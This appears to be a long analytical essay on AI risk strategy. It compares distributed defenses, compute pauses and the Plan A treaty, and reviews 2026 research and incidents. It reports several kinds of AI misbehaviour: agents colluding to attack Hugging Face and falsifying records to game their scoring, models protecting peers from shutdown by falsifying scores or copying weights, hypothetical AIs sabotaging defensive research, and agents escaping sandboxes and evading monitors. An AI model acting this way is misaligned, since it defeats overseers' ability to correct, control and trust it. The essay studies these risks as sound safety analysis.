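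The case for restricting AI models is stronger because nobody can recall a model once it is published, whereas a government can allow the release of a restricted one later. Supporters of restrictions think they have to come first because defenses take time to install, even if good ones are possible.

Supporters of distributed plans can accept much of this argument and still reject its conclusion. It shows that few people should have access to some capabilities, but not that only one or two governments should. The benefit of concentration depends on how dangerous each additional holder is. If each of 1,000 holders has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting the number to one lowers the total risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. A small risk that the sole holder becomes a tyrant would outweigh that reduction.

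The risk per holder may be much higher for states developing superintelligence, because accidents and races matter more than rare malice. If each of ten states had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, leaving only one would lower the total risk from 9.6% to 1%, which could justify accepting a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. If each state's risk were 0.1%, the reduction would be only 0.9 percentage points, too small to justify that risk. Nobody knows these numbers, so neither side can settle the dispute by pointing out that offense-dominant weapons are possible.

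Some people who favor concentrating power also argue that it would be less terrible than it sounds. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, a ruler who cares even slightly about other people could easily afford to give everyone a comfortable life. But some rulers want to dominate or harm people, as North Korea's government shows, and their subjects would have no way to remove them. Even under a generous ruler, people's comfort would depend on one person's goodwill, and that person would control humanity's future.

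A different answer is to strengthen ordinary political institutions without putting one of them in charge. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that people who work on catastrophic risks put too much weight on speeding up defensive technology and too little on institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and reliably neutralize them. Intelligence services and police forces in allied countries already do some of this. Such cooperation fits a distributed plan, but it works badly between hostile powers.

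Control can be divided even where the technology is concentrated, as in Forethought's proposal for a project run by several democratic governments. Elected legislatures could set the goals of the few AI systems able to design the worst weapons. The main difficulty is that governments that share authority may need weeks to agree on a response, and Bostrom fears they would have only hours.

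## When the defenders' own AI systems are misaligned or collude

Defenders would rely on AI to find software flaws, design vaccines and watch for attacks, and when they had only hours to respond, they would have to leave much of the work to it. A distributed plan therefore needs some of the AIs near the frontier to be aligned, as well as a balance of power among them. If five equally strong AIs were all misaligned, none could dominate the others, but people would be unable to stop whatever the five agreed to do.

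The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in July 2025, in the discussion of Buterin's essay on Kokotajlo's post. Demski objected that in AI 2027 the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so Buterin's defenses would have to come from them. If a defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Buterin's scenario requires a much more multipolar world, and Demski doubted that even thousands of leading companies would make the world multipolar enough, because they would all train AI on similar data with similar methods.

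Reliable defenses might not be enough either. Kokotajlo pointed out that France could protect its power grid from every hacker and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden suggested that a government could buy AI from several companies for different military units, so that no one AI controlled the whole army. Kokotajlo expects the United States not to do this, because it would slow the race with China and its leaders would already trust the AI they had. Finnveden saw a deeper problem in that the companies' AIs might all be misaligned, even if they were developed separately.

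### Sabotage that looks like ordinary failure

Tom Davidson questioned whether an AI could hold back defensive research without being caught. If people came up with an insight that the AI should have had, they might become suspicious and train the behavior away. He proposed a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage.

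Kokotajlo thought an AI could pass such tests fairly easily. It could work hard and visibly on many defenses and neglect only the ones that would stop it. A few employees might conclude it was hostile, but they couldn't prove it to the others, because reasonable people disagree about which projects matter.

An honest AI might fail at ten of the 50 projects because research is difficult. If only three of the projects would prevent a takeover, a more capable AI could deliberately fail at just those three and have a better record. Davidson's test is also better at exposing missing ideas than poor work on ideas that everyone already has. Davidson was unsure how much it would help.

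Giving the same projects to AIs from several developers would be a stronger check. If one AI reports that a defense is impossible and another builds it, people have a reason to distrust the first. But this works only if the AIs don't cooperate with one another or make the same mistakes.

### Bargains among AIs, and with people

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. One commenter replied that an AI might do better by siding with people. If three AIs split all future resources equally, each gets a third, but people might offer one of them 80% for its help against the other two. If the joint takeover had a 90% chance of success, joining it would be worth an expected 30% of the resources to each AI, so the human offer would be better if the AI thought it had more than a 37.5%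 chance of receiving the 80%.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought people would be foolish to make such a deal. They couldn't force a superintelligence to keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would have flaws too subtle for them to find.

Davidson was more hopeful, because it takes only one AI to inform on all the others. People can also make promises through legal institutions that they intend to uphold. AIs planning a takeover are already lying and breaking the law, so they have less reason to believe one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. An AI that gains little from extra resources might accept a modest payment, which a few people could offer without everyone's consent.

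Finnveden supports offering deals but wouldn't rely on them. He thinks it less than 50% likely that humanity would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would secure safety. The AIs might also cooperate without trusting each other if each could keep some bargaining power after the takeover. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI to enforce their agreement. Finnveden adds that once AIs are much more capable than people, nobody may be able to judge which of two AIs accusing each other is telling the truth. Davidson answers that some evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers, might stay simple enough for people to understand.

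Deals therefore look most useful early, while people can still check what an informer tells them. They also depend on the AIs being different enough that one would inform on the others.

### Ten safeguards or ten copies of one

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. The table shows how often an attack gets past all of them if they fail independently, if they share a flaw that 1% of attacks exploit, and if they are identical.

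| Number of safeguards | Independent | Shared flaw | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.0% | 10% |

Ten copies of a safeguard are no better than one. Even the small shared flaw makes ten safeguards about a hundred million times worse than ten independent ones, and the first three provide nearly all the benefit. The one advantage of copies is that a developer who finds their flaw can fix it in all of them at once, though a hostile AI may find it first.

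The same reasoning weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a large population of AIs would include some on humanity's side. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. If instead the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, that chance stays at 10% however many there are.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer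 more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a plan that relies on the best systems to check one another.

It can also be hard to tell which models are related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

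Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people might choose the same ones, so these results don't show that the models share goals. But shared mistakes are enough to weaken oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI that checks another company's defensive research could approve a flawed design for the same reason.

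### Experiments on collusion

Different AIs could still choose to cooperate against people. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games. They told the models that this advantage, either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints for the pair, was unfair to the rest. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

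A pact also needed the other player's consent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of its pacts took effect, because it nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude always refused. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1, and nearly all of its pacts took effect. Models from rival companies will therefore make secret agreements, at least in a game, and a model can block the pacts offered to it by refusing. However, the others could learn to choose different partners, and a model that refuses a pact might not report it.

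Refusal also depended heavily on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the other model that had refused, also accepted most of the neutral offers. A game encourages players to win, so these results may exaggerate how readily the models would collude elsewhere. Removing the instruction to maximize points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but made no difference to the eight open-weight models.

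AI systems have also colluded without anyone giving them a means to do so. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that its price coordination had worked.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight leading models tested acted to protect another AI from shutdown, although nobody had told them to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models falsifying the other AI's test scores or secretly copying its parameters to another server. Google DeepMind had argued a few weeks earlier that similar findings about models protecting themselves came largely from prompts that emphasized their goals. Dawn Song, who led the new study, said that its prompts did not mention protecting the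 other AI. The models learned about the other AI from documents they came across during the task, so the setup could still have influenced them.

The most common remedy for collusion is to use a diverse set of AIs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends using AIs with different developers, architectures and training, and regularly adding new ones that haven't learned to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested which differences matter by having AI agents set prices in a simulated market, where higher prices indicate more collusion.

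| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AI agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| One large model and one smaller model | 21% |
| One AI agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient AI agents | 36% |
| Four patient AI agents | 11% |
| Five patient AI agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, information and type of program reduced collusion, but a difference in size barely did, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they fell only with four or five sellers. So a plan can't rely on the number of AIs alone, or assume that a strong AI and a weak one won't collude. Rival companies' chatbots may also be more alike than a chatbot and a simple pricing program are.

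Price-fixing is easier to study than a conspiracy to take power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) found few proposals for preventing AI collusion and called for tests in situations where safety is at stake. Many AI safety methods use one AI to supervise another, and nobody knows which of these methods are most vulnerable to collusion.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep each agent isolated. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and OpenAI let its investigators work on the company's premises for six days.

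The agents don't seem to have wanted power. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they hoped to trick the automated system that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. But they organized themselves well. A few handed out assignments to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

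The report's LessWrong version mentions one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they put a lot of work into falsifying records to fool the scoring system.

The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model can cooperate against their developer's instructions, but little evidence about whether models from rival companies can. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. METR mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up similar channels, but these were separate incidents that did not involve cooperation between companies' systems.

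In a distributed plan, a thousand copies of one model shouldn't count as a thousand defenders. When the attack began, 533 agents had been communicating for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

The investigation had a similar weakness. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. A model from another developer would have been a more independent check, though OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential records.

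### Laws that bind only the defenders

Even an AI that is entirely on people's side has to obey the law, and this can cause harmful delays. Suppose a hostile program doubles the number of computers it controls every hour. If a defensive AI has to wait 12 hours for a court order before entering those computers, the program will control about 4,000 times as many by then.

Barten and Martin point out that an owner who has lost control of an AI can give defenders permission to stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would govern better, and others may not believe it is dangerous. Defenders might then have to leave stopping the AI to a police AI, which can't act before a crime, and an AI that gained power through persuasion and legal business deals might never commit one.

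An intelligence service's AI could act secretly and sometimes outside local law, but another country that discovered this might retaliate. An AI that ran the government or closely advised its leader would have the widest legal powers, but the country would be trusting a single system with nearly everything. Governments could also pass rules that give defensive AIs more freedom. Barten and Martin warn that such rules could themselves threaten the public and would be hard to pass before people understood the danger.

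This handicap is smaller when defenders are protecting themselves than when they are pursuing an AI. A company can repair its own software and a school can filter its air without anyone's permission. Governments can also block a dangerous project before it starts, if they have the political support. The law hinders defenders mostly when they have to stop an AI that is already running on someone else's computers, so countries that expect to do this should agree on emergency powers in advance.

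### Losing influence without a defector

People could also lose control even if no AI conspired and nobody broke a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. Each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, and a company or country that refuses to replace people may fall behind.

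Companies run by AI could come to produce most of the world's output with only a small advantage in growth, if it lasts. Suppose that companies where people make the decisions produce half of the world's output and grow by 2% a year, while companies run by AI produce the other half and grow by 7%. The human-run companies' share falls to about 19% after 30 years and about 8% after 50. People's losses in one area can also lead to losses in another. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI-run companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters.

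This is a particular problem for distributed plans because the competition they rely on to keep any one actor from dominating also causes the harm. A country that required that people, rather than AI, make important decisions would be at a disadvantage unless others did the same. A securing actor could limit the competition for everyone, but its rulers might not need the public either.

One reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so they could tax the AI economy and share the proceeds. That could keep everyone comfortable for a long time. But property and voting rights depend on institutions that enforce them, and those institutions might eventually consist mostly of AI.

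*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a constitutional system that would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, without regarding them as persons. Each of the four would have ways to check the others, much as the branches of a government do. This would make it easier to notice power moving from people to AI while courts and voters can still respond. The proposal is designed for democracies with market economies, so it doesn't address competition from states without such checks.

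Buterin's proposal that everyone should have an AI on their own device, loyal to them, could also help. Such an AI might negotiate with companies for its user, explain a new law, or help thousands of people with the same complaint act together. It wouldn't make people's labor valuable again, and someone without an income might be able to afford only a weak one. Governments could pay for better ones, but they would need to buy from several developers and keep checking for shared flaws, since a single flaw could otherwise mislead a whole country's voters in the same direction.

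## Whether these plans leave the most dangerous years uncovered

Loyal AI assistants, repaired software and buildings with filtered air would take years to spread. Critics of distributed plans doubt the world has that long, because nobody could stop a reckless project in the meantime.

### The case that defenses come too late

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that better algorithms and cheaper chips would then give the same ability to weaker and weaker groups. If all the strongest actors held back together, they would only delay the time when a weaker group could destroy the world, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

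He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone, whoever built it, because developers train these systems without understanding or controlling the goals that result. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. A balance of power would not help, in their view, because the builder would die along with its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring, and states would be prepared to destroy a data center that broke the rules.

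A simple example shows why timing matters so much to these plans. Suppose the number of projects that can cause a catastrophe doubles each year, from one in the first year to sixteen in the fifth, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of causing one.

| Defenses | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Halve each project's risk every year from year 2 | 22% |
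| Halve each project's risk every year from year 4 | 53% |

In the last two cases the defenses improve equally fast, but a two-year delay more than doubles the risk. There is a 30% chance of catastrophe during the delay, before the defenses have any effect.

The argument is much weaker if other people's defenses can contain one project's failure, or if a developer's early accidents are small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would also come late, because no body with the power to enforce it exists. The years before it takes effect are as uncovered under their plan as under Buterin's. The important questions are whether good enough defenses or a good enough enforcer can arrive sooner, and whether anything can protect people until then.

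### Buying time with a soft pause

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes an emergency measure for the timing problem. If he were convinced that liability rules were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

The pause would begin if there were warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. Governments could implement it by registering AI hardware and checking where it is. In Buterin's more advanced version, the hardware would need signed approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each approval would work for every device or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favored company. The bodies might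 also have to prove that they had published the signatures on a blockchain. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online for a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

A 90% cut in computing power would stretch a one-month training run to ten months, and a 99% cut to more than eight years. Either cut would also reduce the number of AI copies that could run at once. Buterin argues that a loss of that size could decide a fast-moving struggle between people and a runaway AI.

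However, the brake has to be in place long before anyone needs it. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new industrial chip carried the lock from today, locked chips would provide 90% of that power in a little over three years and 99% in nearly seven. They would reach those shares sooner if owners retired their old chips early. The critics Buterin was answering feared AGI in three years and superintelligence three years later. On that schedule, even a law passed immediately would barely get enough locked chips into use in time.

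Any one of the three bodies could stop the machines by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would refuse. But if each also had a 5% chance per year of refusing by mistake or to gain leverage, there would be a 14% chance each year of a needless worldwide shutdown. The more the economy relied on AI, the harder everyone would press the three bodies to keep signing.

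A pause that treats all devices alike would also stop the defenders' machines, so AI-driven work on software repairs and vaccines would lose most of its computing power just when that work was most urgent. The pause would be most useful for defenses that need people and factories more than AI, such as installing air filters, or for checking whether the suspect AI was safe.

Buterin calls both the pause and liability rules stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If factories kept making chips during the pause, developers would also have much more computing power after it than before.

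The proposal still needs somebody to enforce it. The countries that make chips would have to require the locks, and somebody would have to inspect the factories of any country that refused. The three bodies could halt everyone's industrial AI, which is a large part of what a securing actor must be able to do. But none of them could run AI while the others were stopped, so the power would be hard to use for conquest. Buterin's plan avoids a ruler, but for a year or two it would depend on a narrow securing actor with hardly any power except to halt industrial AI.

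### A treaty that also spreads power

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts with much stronger control and aims to spread power later. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the transition to superintelligence should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but tries to predict what would happen if they did.

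Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't one of its listed authors, describes the plan's first steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Inspectors then trace existing chips through sales records and, by the plan's estimate, could find 98.5% of them. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centers, where the other's auditors can see what the machines are doing.

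The timetable below combines Alexander's account with one from the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop training new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | The consortium gradually raises a ceiling on AI capability to the level of top human experts |
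| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays there while people and AIs work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments start to hand control of weapons and other critical systems to AIs they have verified as aligned, and development of superintelligence resumes |

The paper argues against waiting much longer than that, partly because agreements break down. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 after a suspension. If the AI deal had an independent 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 43% chance of collapsing between 2029 and 2040. The missing 1.5% of chips are another reason not to wait. By the paper's calculation, a secret project using them could reach a decisive lead, though it would need more than a decade. Better algorithms might also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university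 laboratory, which no treaty of this kind could monitor.

### How much power Plan A really spreads

Developers would have to publish their AI research, so companies that are behind could catch up. The goal is for dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. The United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to about 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and the other countries' combined share from 12% to 45%.

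The two leading powers would also keep each other in check through "mutually assured compute destruction." As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would keep running only while China sent encrypted messages telling them to continue. China would put its own data centers in Canada under the same conditions. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM, the standoff in which states sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence. In this version, the rivals would agree in advance to leave themselves open to attack.

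This plan is a balance of power between Washington and Beijing, since neither can overrule the other. Together they would be a securing actor toward everyone else, controlling the supply of chips and setting the limit on what anyone's AI could do. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who only sort of vote, and he thinks including them isn't strictly necessary because they can't do much with AI without the two leaders. The two governments' joint authority, rather than dispersed power, would answer Yudkowsky's worry about reckless new projects.

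This authority would become harder to keep as power spread. If Europe reached the frontier, the United States might be able to reach only some of its data centers, and China the others. The United States would then have to trust China to help shut down Europe's AI. Forethought adds that Europe and China could cheat together.

At the end of the plan, much of the final authority passes to AIs. Presidents would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. Each country or company could choose its own AI's values, so the plan doesn't require a single ruler. But if the AIs turned out to be misaligned after all, people would have given up their strongest means of resisting.

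### Whether Plan A would hold

Forethought supports slowing down but thinks the plan could make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. Companies could still research better algorithms, but the consortium would ban the use of any it considered too dangerous. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. A breakout that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, and perhaps as little as a day in 2040.

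The other side would then have to detect the violation, decide what to do and destroy the data centers within hours. It might also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by that time would be most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that leaders would go through with it. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, both countries would lose their data centers, and the United States might already have copied its improved AI somewhere else. Both would fall back on chips stored since before the deal, which would leave China with about a tenth of American computing power instead of about half. China would have good reason to join the race rather than carry out the threat, unless its leaders were convinced that the race would kill everyone.

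One possible fix is to let reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would remove the human who, like Petrov, might have time to doubt a false alarm.

Forethought leans toward the opposite plan, in which governments freeze the amount of hardware and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could still allow more chips later, whereas persuading countries to destroy chips they already have would be very hard. However, better software can leak to secret projects more easily than a data center can, and smaller, more efficient AIs may reason in ways that people can't read. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement also prefers to restrict chips, and expects this to gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. In the same discussion, the project conceded that a longer halt, which it calls Plan S,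 might be better than Plan A.

The negotiations might never get that far. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Forethought also fears that these concessions would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. Anthropic wants nearly the reverse of the plan, arguing that America should stay ahead by limiting China's access to chips. It expects transformative AI by 2028, a year before the scenario's deal begins.

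In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls a formal treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother Edouard expect the US and Chinese presidents to make a direct agreement after an AI incident kills many people. Jeremie also warns that the technology to verify such an agreement isn't ready. Building it now would be useful, because frightened leaders might otherwise order a pause that neither could verify.

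Plan A is still the most detailed public answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, and it covers most of the 2030s if the deal lasts. But it protects nobody before 2029, so it would also be too late if the danger came in 2028. In the scenario, the governments act "only in the nick of time", a year before AI would have taken over its own development.

### What companies did without a treaty

Until governments agree on something, companies can hold back voluntarily. Several times in 2026 they did.

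| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from September 20 |

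OpenAI's August pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used the time to isolate untrusted code and restrict network access. It also expanded a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every step. The company expects staff to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning about a serious violation is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so OpenAI accepted both extra expense and delay despite heavy competition.

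Despite the precautions, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its own defenses. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route that agents could have used while evading its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

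Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

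Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. By December 1, AISI had published tests of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay may well have made the models safer, but it was too short for the rest of the world to build much protection.

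The companies' longer-term promises are mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for coordination across the industry and between countries. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, the only one of the essay's three steps it committed to taking without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access.

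Employees of AI companies went further in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked governments to control the speed of development. Fist, Khan and colleagues evaluated the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, especially if governments did it badly. They still recommend that governments prepare by deciding in advance at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want the United States to gain time by extending its lead over China, whereas Plan A would gain time by letting China catch up.

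On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could make a broken promise more visible, but the accord doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run.

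### How much time voluntary restraint can buy

A company that pauses alone can stop for only about as long as its lead before rivals catch up. The top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index has typically held that position for about seven weeks. An 11-day pause would use up about a fifth of such a lead, and a six-month pause would last more than three times as long as the lead. Anthropic states the same reasoning in its revised policy. A company can fix a faulty network during a short pause, but at present none could pause for the years that alignment might require without falling far behind.

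One company's caution also does little to reduce the total risk. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total annual risk is 9.6%. It falls only to 8.7% if one company halves its risk, but to 4.9% if all five do. So the most valuable result of a pause may be a method that competitors can copy. OpenAI's monitoring rules could serve as one if other companies learned the details and accepted the downsides.

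Voluntary acts can add up in this way, as Critch hopes, and they have some public support. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely (2026) cites in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. But josefely wrote the essay partly to explain to people who want a slowdown why one country can't achieve it alone. Public pressure on American companies would help only while they stayed ahead of companies elsewhere.

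The pauses of 2026 also came after something had gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is fatal. They show that companies will respond to frightening but survivable incidents. This helps distributed plans if such incidents usually come before a catastrophe, but it hardly helps if a capable AI hides its intentions until it is ready to act.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt there will be a short, uniquely dangerous period. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did.

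"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and their adoption. A new model can appear overnight, but hospitals and factories have to reorganize their work before it changes much. Electric motors took around forty years to make factories substantially more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

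Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power over the world. They say its power depends on the money, machines and permissions that people give it, which people can limit. They don't think AI will be much better than trained people with good tools at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative of the major risks.

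Their policy recommendations resemble a distributed plan. They favor resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover, over keeping AI in a few hands. They would put many of the defenses where attacks arrive. For example, an email provider can block fraudulent messages whether or not an AI wrote them. They argue that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure and make everyone less safe.

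If they are right, the example in which the number of dangerous projects doubles every year is misleading, because defenders would have years of warning before anyone could use new capabilities to cause a catastrophe. But the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how likely either development is.

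### What the evidence of 2026 says about speed

AI has spread through the economy more slowly than the models have improved. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. In software security, repairs have likewise lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. Slow adoption is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of economic change, but it makes defense harder, because an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while the defender has to persuade thousands of organizations to install an update.

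The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't the same as acting against one's own interests, so the experiment doesn't quite refute their prediction. But it makes it harder to assume that the limit of persuasion is close to what skilled humans can do today.

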